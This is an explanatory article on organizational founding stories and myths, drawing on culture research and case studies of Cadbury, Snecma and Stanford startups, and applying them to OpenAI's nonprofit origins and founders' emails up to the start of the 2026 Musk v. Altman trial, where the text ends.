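# Founding stories and organizational myths at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

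## What organizational stories are and how they are thought to carry culture

An organizational story is an account of a particular past event that members of an organization retell because they think it shows how things work there. A founding story is one about why and how the organization began. Nearly every workplace has a few organizational stories, and most are told only among the people who work there. AI companies' stories about themselves also circulate publicly. Executives repeat them in interviews, companies publish them on their blogs, and lawyers have argued over them in court.

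OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. A group of people who had left OpenAI started Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and grew out of DeepMind, a London startup that Google bought in 2014. Their best-known stories concern OpenAI's nonprofit start, its cautious release of a language model in 2019, its board's removal of the chief executive in 2023, the departure that produced Anthropic, and DeepMind's mission to "solve intelligence". It is hard to determine whether such stories affect what employees do, and researchers who study organizations have spent about half a century developing concepts for examining the question.

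### Three levels of culture

Much of the vocabulary comes from Edgar Schein, a psychologist at MIT's Sloan School of Management who also consulted for companies. His *Organizational Culture* (1990) defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while coping with its problems. When these assumptions work well enough, the group teaches them to new members as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Under this definition, slogans and dress codes may be signs of a culture but are not the culture itself.

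Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, distinguished a culture from its signs by how easily an outsider can see them. The most visible signs are artifacts, which include the building, the clothes, the way people address each other, the products, the ceremonies, the charter, and the stories people tell. Artifacts are easy to observe, but it is difficult to work out what they mean to the people who live with them. Schein gives the example of pyramids, which both the Egyptians and the Maya built. The Egyptian pyramids were tombs, while the Mayan ones were temples as well as tombs.

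Espoused values, the level below artifacts, are the values an organization says it holds. Some guide conduct, while others are aspirations or rationalizations for what people were going to do anyway. Hewlett-Packard's celebrated creed, "The HP Way", praised consensus and teamwork, but engineers in the company's computer division found that getting ahead took competitiveness and politics.

Basic assumptions are the deepest level, and members take them so much for granted that they find the alternatives inconceivable. An assumption begins as one person's proposal. For example, when sales fall in a young business, a manager who believes in advertising may propose buying more of it, which everyone else regards as only the manager's opinion. If the business does so and sales recover, and the same thing happens the next time, the group comes to share the opinion. Eventually its members forget that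 anyone needed persuading.

Some beliefs are never tested that way. Schein's examples are moral questions and matters outside the group's control, where members can only confirm a belief to one another and may hold on to it because it is comforting. An AI lab's conviction that the world is better off with the lab at the frontier seems to be a belief of this sort, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Stories presumably have more influence on convictions like this than on beliefs about advertising budgets.

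A story is an artifact. It may express an espoused value and reflect a basic assumption, but an outsider cannot tell from the story alone whether it does either. Schein called stories "especially problematic" as evidence because their lesson is unclear to anyone who does not already know the underlying assumptions.

### Why stories rank second

An embedding mechanism is Schein's term for a means by which leaders pass on culture. Schein (2010), in *How Leaders Embed and Transmit Culture*, a chapter of the same book, listed twelve of them in two groups. The six primary mechanisms are things leaders do:

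- what they pay attention to, measure and control
- how they react to crises
- where they put resources
- what they model, teach and coach
- whom they reward with pay and status
- whom they hire, promote and push out

The six secondary mechanisms are the organization's structure, procedures, rituals, buildings, stories about events and people, and formal statements of philosophy. Schein argued that in a young organization, these work only when they are consistent with the primary mechanisms. When they aren't, people either ignore the secondary mechanisms or fight over them.

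Suppose a factory requires safety glasses on the shop floor. The plant manager walks in without any, a trainee in her first week refuses to let him past, and he apologizes and goes back for a pair. Employees tell new hires this story for years. If the manager also stops the line when a machine guard breaks and promotes supervisors with good safety records, the story summarizes what new hires will soon see for themselves. But if he shouts about missed production targets and never asks about injuries, new hires will notice within two weeks, and people will come to treat the story as a joke or a grievance.

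Schein's real-life example of the good version is a former chief executive of Alcoa, the aluminum company, who insisted that safety be the first item on every meeting agenda. Schein thought the message got across because the attention was consistent, not because it was intense. Newcomers see a great deal of such behavior and can interpret it without a training session or a story.

Stories also rank low because they are ambiguous. The tale of the glasses could teach that rules bind everyone, or only that this manager is a good sort. Schein gives an example from Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker he knew well. People there and elsewhere liked to tell how its founder, Ken Olsen, had asked who would ever want a computer in their home, as evidence that he had failed to foresee home computing. Olsen did make the remark, but according to Schein he was talking about computers that would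 control everything in a house, and he welcomed computers at home for work and play.

The ranking applies most strongly to young organizations. As a company matures, Schein wrote, its procedures, rituals and stated values become the main means of maintaining the culture, and they begin to limit who can become a leader. A story that once only illustrated the founder's behavior can end up constraining the founder's successors. The ranking also depends on who experienced an event. How leaders react to a crisis is a primary mechanism, and people who were there learn from it directly, with their anxiety at the time helping to fix it in memory. People who join later get only the story, so the same crisis can be a primary mechanism for some employees and a secondary one for others.

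The ranking is also a judgment, not a measured result. Schein based it largely on cases he had observed as a consultant, and he acknowledged in 1990 that this kind of research lacks the rigor of quantitative hypothesis testing and that the field was still looking for hypotheses. The ranking is a sensible default, but evidence from a particular company could overturn it.

### Myth, legitimacy and decoupling

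Anthropologists and folklorists use "myth" to mean a story that people retell to explain and justify what their group is, whether or not the story is accurate. In everyday speech, the word means a falsehood. Bronisław Malinowski, who did his fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands, argued that myths serve the practical purpose of maintaining traditions and justifying the social order by tying it to past events. A company's founding story could be accurate in every date and quotation and still be a myth if people use it in this way.

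*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), the most cited paper on myth in organizations, uses "myth" in yet another sense, to mean the rules that a whole society takes for granted about what a proper organization looks like. Examples are that a serious company has a personnel department, or that a modern one does research and development. Organizations follow these rules partly because they work and partly because it would look negligent not to. A story about a company's own beginnings is not a myth in this sense, but two of Meyer and Rowan's other ideas apply well to such stories.

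Legitimacy is the belief of staff, regulators or the public that an organization's conduct is proper. Meyer and Rowan argued that having the expected structures gives an organization an account of itself that protects its conduct from being questioned, and that this helps it survive regardless of how efficient it is. In one of their examples, a company may hire economists whose analyses nobody reads or believes, but the analyses still reassure investors and help a manager show that a failed plan was prudently made.

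The other idea is decoupling, a gap between what an organization formally says about itself and what it routinely does. Meyer and Rowan explained it as a way to handle conflicting demands to satisfy general rules about how an organization should look and to get particular work done. An organization that defies the rules, or openly admits that they don't fit the work, loses support. One that promises reform concedes that its present arrangement is illegitimate. Many organizations instead keep the formal structure, let the work diverge from it, and avoid examining the difference closely. Their goals become vague and their inspections ceremonial. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals make treating patients their goal and try not to dwell on cure rates.

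Meyer and Rowan thought that people inside a decoupled organization usually act in good faith, and that their confidence in one another may be what keeps the work going. So a gap between a company's story and its practice does not show that anyone is lying.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but nobody can easily inspect what a school has produced. AI labs resemble both. Anyone can try a lab's model and compare it with a rival's, but it is much harder to check from outside whether the lab is developing the technology responsibly. Most of the labs' stories support the claim that it is. If Meyer and Rowan are right, this is where a gap between what a lab says and what it does is most likely to develop and last.

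### Rhetorical history and forgetting

The leaders Schein describes often tell stories without much of a plan. Olsen used to say that he was not smart enough to make decisions alone and got smart by listening to a group argue, and he seems to have meant it. Other uses of the past are more deliberate. Suddaby, Foster and Quinn Trank (2010), in *Rhetorical history as a source of competitive advantage*, argued that managers can shape a firm's history to motivate people, persuade them and frame what they do, inside and outside the firm, and that skill at this can be a rare asset. They called this rhetorical history, "the strategic use of the past as a persuasive strategy" toward the people a firm depends on.

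The idea rests on a distinction between the past, which is everything that happened, and history, which is what somebody selects from the small part that left traces and gives a meaning to in the present. *Rhetorical History as Institutional Work* (Suddaby, Israelsen and colleagues, 2023) concludes from this that a history persuades more by being plausible than by being accurate. There are still limits on how the past can be retold, because listeners care who is speaking and whether that person has the standing to tell the story, and they compare it with whatever else they believe about the events. This comparison limits what the AI labs can plausibly say, because the events are recent, many of the participants now work for competitors, and much of their correspondence has come out in litigation.

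Selecting some events means dropping others. Organizational forgetting is the loss of past events from an organization's account of itself, by design or by neglect. It is by design when, for example, someone writing the anniversary page leaves out a co-founder who sued. A 1932 experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, described by Suddaby and colleagues, shows how neglect can work. Bartlett had people read a story from Indigenous folklore and asked them to recall it at intervals. The parts that did not fit the readers' own culture and experience were the most likely to disappear, though nobody had decided to remove them. Someone reading a company's finished account cannot tell which kind of forgetting produced it without earlier drafts or the word of somebody who was involved.

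### Five questions to put to a company story

Each of the labs' stories raises the same five questions, and each question needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **What do people tell, and who tells it?** The evidence is the tellings themselves, with their dates: blog posts, interviews, onboarding talks, testimony. Versions from founders, from people who left and from journalists often differ. A founder's version may also change between one year and the next, and a dated change is worth more than any single telling.

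2. **What happened, as far as documents from the time can establish it?** Emails, incorporation papers, contracts and the original announcements count for most here. Memories that people offer years later count for less, because they have been through many retellings by then. Court exhibits are useful because their authors were mostly not writing for the public, though lawyers chose which ones to put forward.

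3. **What present choice do people use the story to justify?** The occasion of the telling is the best guide. A story about past caution means one thing at a reunion and another in a post that announces a new product. Such evidence can show that the story accompanied an argument. It can rarely show that the story caused the decision.

4. **What does the story leave out?** The way to find out is to compare the telling with the documents and with the versions of people who lost the argument at the time. All accounts omit things. An omission matters when putting the missing piece back would change the lesson.

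5. **Does the practice in the story still exist?** This calls for evidence of recent conduct: what the company released and how, where it spent its money and computing power, who can overrule whom. A current policy document is not enough on its own, since it establishes only an espoused value, and decoupling is common enough that the conduct needs a separate check.

None of the five directly addresses what employees believe, and stories told to the public are poor evidence of it. A chief executive who tells a reporter the founding story chooses a version with regulators, customers, investors and possible recruits in mind. A handful of founders and communications staff produce most of what outsiders hear, while thousands of employees say nothing in public. Schein also noted that a company of any size has subcultures, which can conflict, so a safety researcher and a salesperson may both know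 the story well but draw opposite lessons from it, or none.

Better evidence of belief comes from messages employees sent each other that later became public, or from sacrifices they made, such as resigning or giving up shares. Accounts by former staff also help, though people who leave and then speak about it are seldom typical of those who stayed.

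## What studies of other companies' stories have found

People who tell a story about their company often mean it as proof that the company is unlike any other. In 1983 Joanne Martin, Martha Feldman, Mary Jo Hatch and Sim Sitkin pointed out that the stories people use for this purpose are not unique at all. They called this the uniqueness paradox. Seven kinds of story turned up in almost the same form in a wide variety of organizations, and each answers a question an employee might well have:

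- What happens when a senior person breaks a rule and a junior one has to enforce it?
- Is the big boss human?
- Can the little person rise to the top?
- Will I get fired?
- Will the organization help me if I have to move?
- How will the boss react to a mistake?
- How will the organization deal with obstacles?

The plant manager who went back for his safety glasses is an example of the rule-breaking story. IBM employees told one about a young security guard who stopped the chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., because he had the wrong badge. Watson waited while someone fetched the right one. At Revlon, the cosmetics company, a receptionist tried to stop the founder, Charles Revson, from walking off with the sign-in sheet, and Revson fired her. These two stories have the same plot but opposite morals, and all seven kinds of story have both a flattering and an unflattering version.

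Martin and her colleagues thought the stories recur because working for any organization involves the same tensions. Employees think of themselves as anyone's equal but work in a hierarchy, so they tell stories about rules, promotion and whether the boss is human. They want security that no employer can promise, so they tell stories about firing, moving and mistakes. The stories about obstacles concern how much control anyone has over events. Flattering versions also let employees share in the company's credit, while unflattering ones let them distance themselves from the company. This explanation is plausible, but collecting and comparing stories cannot test it. There is better evidence that the stories recur, and because they do, a good story is weak evidence that a company differs from its competitors.

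### Reasons that arrived later

Cadbury, the British chocolate maker, seems to have had a distinctive past. The Cadbury family were Quakers, and the familiar story is that their faith led them to treat workers well at their Bournville factory in Birmingham. Michael Rowlinson and John Hassard questioned this in 1993, after extensive research in the company's historical collection. They argued that Cadbury developed its labor-management institutions under the influence of late nineteenth-century social movements, and that the company's published histories, notably those around its centenary in 1931, added the Quaker explanation afterwards. If they are right, the family's faith and the institutions were both real, but the histories added the connection between them.

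Rowlinson, Hassard and Smith (2015) returned to the case in *Source criticism corporate history and corporate social responsibility* to criticize a later writer's use of sources. They thought the writer should have consulted a passage about the Ten Hours Act of 1847, which restricted the working hours of women and young children in Britain. Some employers told the factory inspectors that they would go back to the old system regardless. Karl Marx called a letter from one of them, the philanthropist Ashworth, "repulsive in its Quaker manner". Evidently a Quaker employer could also fight limits on working hours, so Quakerism alone does not explain what happened at Bournville.

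The family's religion could still be part of the explanation. Quakers may have been unusually receptive to the reform movements of their day, and devout owners might see no need to mention religion in papers about factory committees. An invented tradition can also become a real influence later, if managers who grew up with it try to live up to it.

Hindsight affected more recent memories at Cadbury too. During the 1960s the company diversified, reorganized itself into divisions and went through a merger. The prevalent account of how its culture changed in those years relies mostly on later interviews with managers. *Strategy, structure and culture* compares that account with the minutes of board meetings, which cast doubt on the idea that management had intended the change. Both Cadbury studies concern one firm, but they check later accounts against documents from the time, which many studies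 of company stories lack.

### Forgetting in print

Anteby and Molnár (2012), in *Collective Memory Meets Organizational Identity*, studied what Snecma, France's largest aircraft-engine manufacturer, left out of its own account over almost fifty years. Charles de Gaulle's government created the company in 1945, and its employees associated it with French technological independence. But it twice depended heavily on foreigners. After the war, 120 German and Austrian engineers and technicians, led by the former BMW engineer Oestrich, developed the ATAR, the military engine that was Snecma's first great success. From around 1970, Snecma built the CFM56 civilian engine with the American company General Electric, which contributed the most complex part.

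Anteby and Molnár obtained 309 of the 347 bulletins that Snecma sent to all its staff between 1953 and 1999 and had two coders classify the contents by topic. Fewer than five of the 5,622 pages explicitly mentioned the Germans. Nearly 300 pages covered activities related to GE, but only 18 discussed the collaboration itself.

They distinguished two techniques. Structural omission means repeatedly leaving out whatever contradicts the company's idea of itself. A 1981 article described in detail how Snecma's main plant produced a new version of the CFM56 but mentioned GE only in a footnote, which said that "as we all know" the engine was a joint project. In a 1999 New Year message, the director of the Villaroche plant told employees that every engine that had made Snecma famous in the past fifty years was born there. This was technically correct because the ATAR, which the Germans had designed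 elsewhere, was finished 51 years earlier, just outside the period he mentioned.

Preemptive neutralization means mentioning an awkward fact together with something that makes it harmless. Oestrich's obituary in the bulletin noted that he had taken French citizenship. When editors did write about the partnership with GE, they often added that the French government had requested it. More than half of the 18 pages on the collaboration included a patriotic justification of this kind.

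This organizational forgetting happened only in public. Snecma's employees knew that Germans had worked there, and many of the 70 retirees interviewed for the study had worked with people from GE. Yet in all but four interviews, the retirees said that Snecma made the CFM56 and did not mention GE in that connection. They had apparently learned to talk about the company this way without coming to believe that it did everything alone.

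The page counts probably exaggerate the effect somewhat, since an article about engine deliveries might leave out the partner to be brief. Anteby and Molnár also did not compare Snecma with a similar company that discussed its foreign partners openly, so their conclusion that forgetting helped preserve Snecma's national identity is an interpretation. They said the study was not designed to find out how common such forgetting is.

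### Experiments on belief and behavior

In an experiment, Joanne Martin and Melanie Powers tried to convince MBA students that a company had a practice of avoiding layoffs. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Stories Persuade* (2003), some students got only a story, some got statistics showing that the company had much lower turnover than its competitors, some got both, and some got a policy statement from an executive. The students who got only the story believed the claim more than any other group.

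This result is popular with people who teach executives to tell stories, but it is narrower than they tend to suggest. Turnover is an indirect measure of layoffs, because people also quit, so the story was not tested against the best possible statistics. The students had no jobs at stake. The experiment measured whether they believed a claim about a company, not whether they would act differently.

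*The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* found that statistics were more persuasive than stories, and that vivid statistics still had an effect after a week. In the experiment, people read a message containing either a story or statistics, in a vivid or a plain version, and answered questions about their beliefs immediately, after 48 hours or after a week. Vividness may therefore account for some of the persuasiveness that people attribute to stories. How long the effect lasts matters for a founding story because employees may hear it in their first week and are supposed to act on it years later.

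*Narratives as Sources of Stability and Change in Organizations*, by Vaara, Sonenshein and Boje, describes a field experiment by Sean Martin that tested how stories affected new hires' behavior on the job at a large information technology company. The stories varied in whether the main character upheld or violated the company's values and in how senior that character was. Stories about low-ranking employees who upheld the values were associated with more helping and less misconduct than similar stories about more senior people. Stories in which a senior person violated the values reduced helping the most.

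So stories can affect conduct, at least among newcomers at one company who had little else to guide them. The rank effect suggests that founding stories may do less to improve conduct, since their heroes are nearly always the founders. If the result holds elsewhere, a story about an ordinary engineer who delayed a launch should improve new hires' behavior more than one about a chief executive who did the same, and a story about a chief executive who broke a promise should make their behavior noticeably worse.

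Stories may also influence people outside the company. Vaara and colleagues describe a statistical study by Martens, Jennings and Jennings (2007), who found that storytelling was associated with a firm's ability to raise capital. This is a correlation, and firms with better prospects may have better stories to tell. But if stories do help raise capital, a company could have good reason to keep telling one even if it has no effect on staff.

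### A success story during a crisis

*Narratives and Organizational Dynamics* (Geiger and Antonacopoulou, 2009) describes a British firm of about 400 people, which it calls Bio-Mule. The firm had a story about why it succeeded, and people kept telling it while the firm was in serious trouble. Bio-Mule had been a research unit of a chemical conglomerate. After becoming independent in 1999, it began manufacturing biological drugs for other companies. In 2004 its owners invested heavily in large production facilities, which it struggled to run, and it lost a key customer.

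Geiger and Antonacopoulou interviewed 38 people at the company, four clients and an outside consultant. Employees attributed the company's success to "customer intimacy", meaning that they worked very closely with each client and did what the client wanted. Between 86 and 91 percent of senior managers, middle managers and operational staff told some version of this story, including people who had joined too recently to have seen the early successes.

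A few people told a different story, in which customer intimacy was part of the problem. Clients had so much say that the company kept changing its processes and never got them stable enough to meet regulatory requirements. The chief executive told this story, but only 7 percent of the middle managers did. The clients explained the closeness differently, saying they watched Bio-Mule closely because they did not trust it to manufacture their products properly.

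Geiger and Antonacopoulou think this explains how the success story survived. Unreliable processes made clients anxious, anxious clients demanded more contact, and employees could take that contact as evidence that clients valued intimacy. The company's failures kept seeming to confirm the story, so nobody had to silence the critics.

The mechanism is fairly convincing, but the interviews probably made the consensus look stronger than it was. The interviewers asked about "key success factors today and in the past", which encourages people to tell a success story. They also collected all the accounts at about the same time, so the evidence of how the story developed comes from people's memories. A company with new factories and no approved processes might also have been slow to change regardless of what its employees said about customers. Geiger and Antonacopoulou acknowledge that Bio-Mule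 may be an extreme case.

### Breaking the founder's deal

The largest body of evidence on founding ideas comes from a project at Stanford that followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley. It did not study stories directly. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, examined what happened when a company departed from its founder's idea of how to employ people. Researchers asked founders whether they had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start, and asked the current chief executives a parallel question about the present. They sorted the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the firm, whom it would hire and how it would coordinate their work. Five combinations were common:

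| Model | What keeps people | Whom the firm hires | How it coordinates work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Peers and culture |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | People who fit in | Peers and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Formal procedures |
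| Autocracy | Money | People with the right skills | Direct oversight |

Baron and colleagues note that the commitment model drew partly on the legend of Hewlett-Packard, so one company's story may have influenced how people set up other companies.

For 101 firms, the researchers had figures on annual staff turnover between 1991 and 1995, which averaged about 13 percent. Turnover rose with the number of dimensions on which the current chief executive's model differed from the founder's. Their simplest regression predicts the square root of turnover, starting from 2.594 for a firm that had changed nothing and adding 0.660 for each dimension changed, up to three. Squaring the predictions puts annual turnover about 14 percentage points higher at a firm that changed all three than at one that changed none. (The article gives 3.92 points because it squares the difference between the predictions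 instead of taking the difference between their squares.) The extra departures seemed to be concentrated among the longest-serving employees, and firms with higher turnover tended to perform worse afterwards.

Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, followed firms from the same project until June 2001. Of 154 firms, 28 failed, and changing the model roughly tripled the failure rate. Bringing in an outside chief executive had no appreciable effect on that rate. None of the firms that started with a commitment model failed, though there were only 11 in the sample. Changing the model did not significantly affect a firm's chances of going public. But among the 42 firms that went public during the study, those that had changed models without bringing in an outside chief executive saw their market value grow about 5 percent a month more slowly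 than those that had done neither. For firms that had done both, the gap was about 3 percent. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the people who made the original deal change it themselves.

These results are correlational. The researchers did not know when a firm had changed its model, so in the turnover study, departures might have caused the change rather than resulted from it. The survival study included only failures that came after the interviews, which avoids this problem, but some hidden trouble could still have caused both the new model and the failure.

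The founders may have misremembered their intentions, since what they told the interviewers was itself a kind of founding story. Baron and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Founders' recollections predicted how much administration a firm had years later, while current chief executives' descriptions did not. If people had been adjusting their accounts to fit the present, one would expect the reverse.

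The Stanford findings make it more credible that what founders set up has lasting effects, but they do not establish that the effects last because of stories. Employees can also learn how a company treats people from their pay, their managers and who gets promoted, which are closer than stories to Schein's primary mechanisms.

### From retelling to conduct

When everyone at a company tells the same story and acts in line with it, the story may have influenced them. But a leader who rewards the behavior may also happen to like the story, or employees may tell it to explain what they were already doing. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to compare the behavior of people who heard the story with that of similar people who didn't, or at least compare people who heard different versions. Of the studies here, only the experiment with new hires comes close to this. Martin and Powers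 also ran an experiment, but they measured belief rather than behavior. The Stanford researchers measured what firms and employees did but not what stories they told, and the studies of Cadbury, Snecma and Bio-Mule each cover only one company.

Retelling a story isn't good evidence that people believe it. One junior employee at Bio-Mule said staff were "really getting brainwashed with it", but also thought most of the company believed it. People also adjust what they say to their audience. In a study by Scott Sonenshein that Vaara and colleagues describe, working professionals wrote privately about an issue at work, then wrote a memo about it to a boss, a subordinate or a colleague. The memos used more economic language and less moral language than the private versions. At an AI lab with a public mission, people could well feel the opposite pressure, to use more moral language in public than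 among themselves.

Another objection is that a company may have no single story to retell. Snecma's bulletins described the partnership with GE as one between equals, but in 1973 its labor council, which employees elected, warned that Snecma must not become a "subcontractor to GE". Rice Business' *Why Stories Companies Tell Themselves Are Serious Business* describes groups inside an organization that respond to a crisis by telling stories that blame others. Both sides in such a dispute may be retelling the same events, so counting how often people mention an event would miss the disagreement.

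Stories may still have an effect even if this objection is correct. A group that tells its own version of the founding may act on it, for instance by refusing to work on a project or by leaving.

### Predictions for AI labs

The studies suggest four things to look for in the stories of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These are only reasonable guesses, because none of the companies studied was an AI lab and most were much less famous.

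1. **The labs' stories will resemble one another.** If the uniqueness paradox applies, each lab will offer its founding motives or an act of restraint as proof that it is different, and competitors will be telling stories with much the same plot. A lab whose story rests on a commitment that others neither made nor claim to have made would count against this.

2. **Later versions will have tidier reasons than the documents.** As at Cadbury, a principle may get credit for a decision that had several causes. As at Snecma, people at the labs may leave out their dependence on rich partners, or mention it only along with a reason why the mission required it. Letters and announcements from the time that give the same reasons as the later story, in about the same proportions, would contradict the prediction.

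3. **When a lab changes what it promised its staff, long-serving people will leave.** The Stanford results suggest that this should happen even if the chief executive stays, and perhaps more so. This stretches the original finding, which was about employment and not about missions, but many people joined these labs because of the mission. Departures spread evenly between old and new staff would count against it, as would departures that follow pay offers more closely than broken promises.

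4. **The dominant story will survive a crisis, and rival versions will appear beside it.** After a serious failure or conflict, leaders should go on telling roughly the same story, perhaps presenting the crisis as further proof of it, while other groups tell versions that put the blame elsewhere. The clearest counterexample would be a lab that publicly gave up a favorite story because of what had happened and then changed the practice that the story defended.

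## OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit and the 2026 trial over it

OpenAI's founding story goes roughly like this. In 2015 a group of researchers and investors worried that one company, most likely Google, would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They started a nonprofit laboratory so that the research would not have to make money and everyone would benefit from it. In 2017 they realized that AGI would cost far more than donors would give, so they added a for-profit company to pay for it and kept the same mission.

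OpenAI has told the second half of this story mostly in reply to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and sued it in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the jury the first half, testifying that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The lawsuit also made many of the founders' emails and private notes public, so readers can check the story in unusual detail.

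### What the founders wrote in 2015 and 2016

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on December 11, 2015 as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, signed the announcement with the rest of the team. They argued that researchers without financial obligations could focus better on benefiting people, and they expressed confidence in both "the goal and the structure". They promised to share any patents and to strongly encourage researchers to publish. Higginbotham (2015) described a broader commitment the same day in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reporting that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

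The founders' emails mention Google, though the announcement does not. Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives* compiles many of these emails from court exhibits and OpenAI's releases. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", with startup-like pay for the staff. In April 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI to keep AI's power widely distributed and out of the control of any one company or person.

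So the later story is accurate about the motive, but it leaves out that the first plan put only five people in charge. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide, and Musk agreed to all of it.

The founders also expected the story to help with hiring. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his new staff large counteroffers. He reported that the staff felt great and were telling each other that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. This is rare evidence of employees using a founding story among themselves, although it comes from their boss. The day after the launch, OpenAI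 also raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, from an initial offer of $175,000, and asked everyone to promise to ignore counteroffers. Because of the raise, we can't tell how many would have stayed for the mission alone.

The announcement also said that the funders had committed $1 billion. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce the larger figure to "avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) states that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

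The founders expressed more reservations about openness in private than in interviews. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing everything could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. For now, though, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

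OpenAI quoted this exchange in its March 2024 post to show, correctly, that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. But the quotation in the body of the post stops just before the words about recruitment, which make the early openness look partly like a hiring tactic. This resembles, on a much smaller scale, the structural omission that Anteby and Molnár found in Snecma's bulletins. Brockman was willing to tell outsiders that the openness might be temporary. In March 2016 he drafted a reply to a *Wired* fact checker saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later, and Musk approved it.

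### The quarrel over a for-profit

Musk doubted the structure from the start, writing in November 2015 that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. By mid-2017 the others had come to a similar view because of the cost of computing power. Sutskever told Musk in June that the smallest computer cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger, and estimated in July that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

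OpenAI published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), along with a text message in which Brockman described a meeting on July 13. According to Brockman, Musk said a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be any more. Eight days later, Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit in 2018.

They could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, hold more than half the equity and have initial control. Altman later testified that Musk had first asked for 90 percent (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*). On September 15 Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit.

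On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman about concerns they had been afraid to raise, and asked for a meeting that day to resolve them. They argued that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and that Musk's terms would let him become the dictator. They also told Altman that they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his reasons kept changing. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk answered within minutes that the discussions were over. He wrote that they could start their own company or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay.

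OpenAI's December 2024 post includes the whole email, but its summary of events mentions only the objection to Musk and so presents the founders as protecting the mission from his ambition. In the full email, they also distrusted Altman's motives and, to some extent, their own.

Musk and Brockman both thought about how a change of structure would look. According to notes of a call that September, Musk wanted to move from a nonprofit to a company that was still "essentially philanthropic", and said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". In January 2018 Brockman wrote that the moral high ground was OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he thought they should try their best to "remain a non-profit", because their duty should be to humanity. This is close to what Suddaby and colleagues mean by rhetorical history, except that the founders were planning how to present events that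 hadn't happened yet.

Musk soon concluded that OpenAI would fail against Google unless it joined Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

### From the Charter to a public benefit corporation

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a page of principles that it still cites. Altman had sent Musk a draft, and Musk replied "Sounds fine". The Charter defines the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps somebody else achieve this. It states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity and that OpenAI expects to need substantial resources. It does not use the word "nonprofit". By then Altman was designing an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested.

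The result was OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their returns. OpenAI also said that its daily work was not changing and that it was focusing exclusively on new AI technologies, "not commercial products", three and a half years before it released ChatGPT.

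In 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says the Foundation controls the corporation and owns a stake in it worth about $130 billion. People disagree about how much control the Foundation has. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kahn's analysis, in which one question for the court was whether the founders had broken a trust by ending the nonprofit board's sole control.

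### Musk v. Altman

The three-week trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use a gift for its intended charitable purpose, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He wanted well over $100 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, both men to be removed, and the new structure to end.

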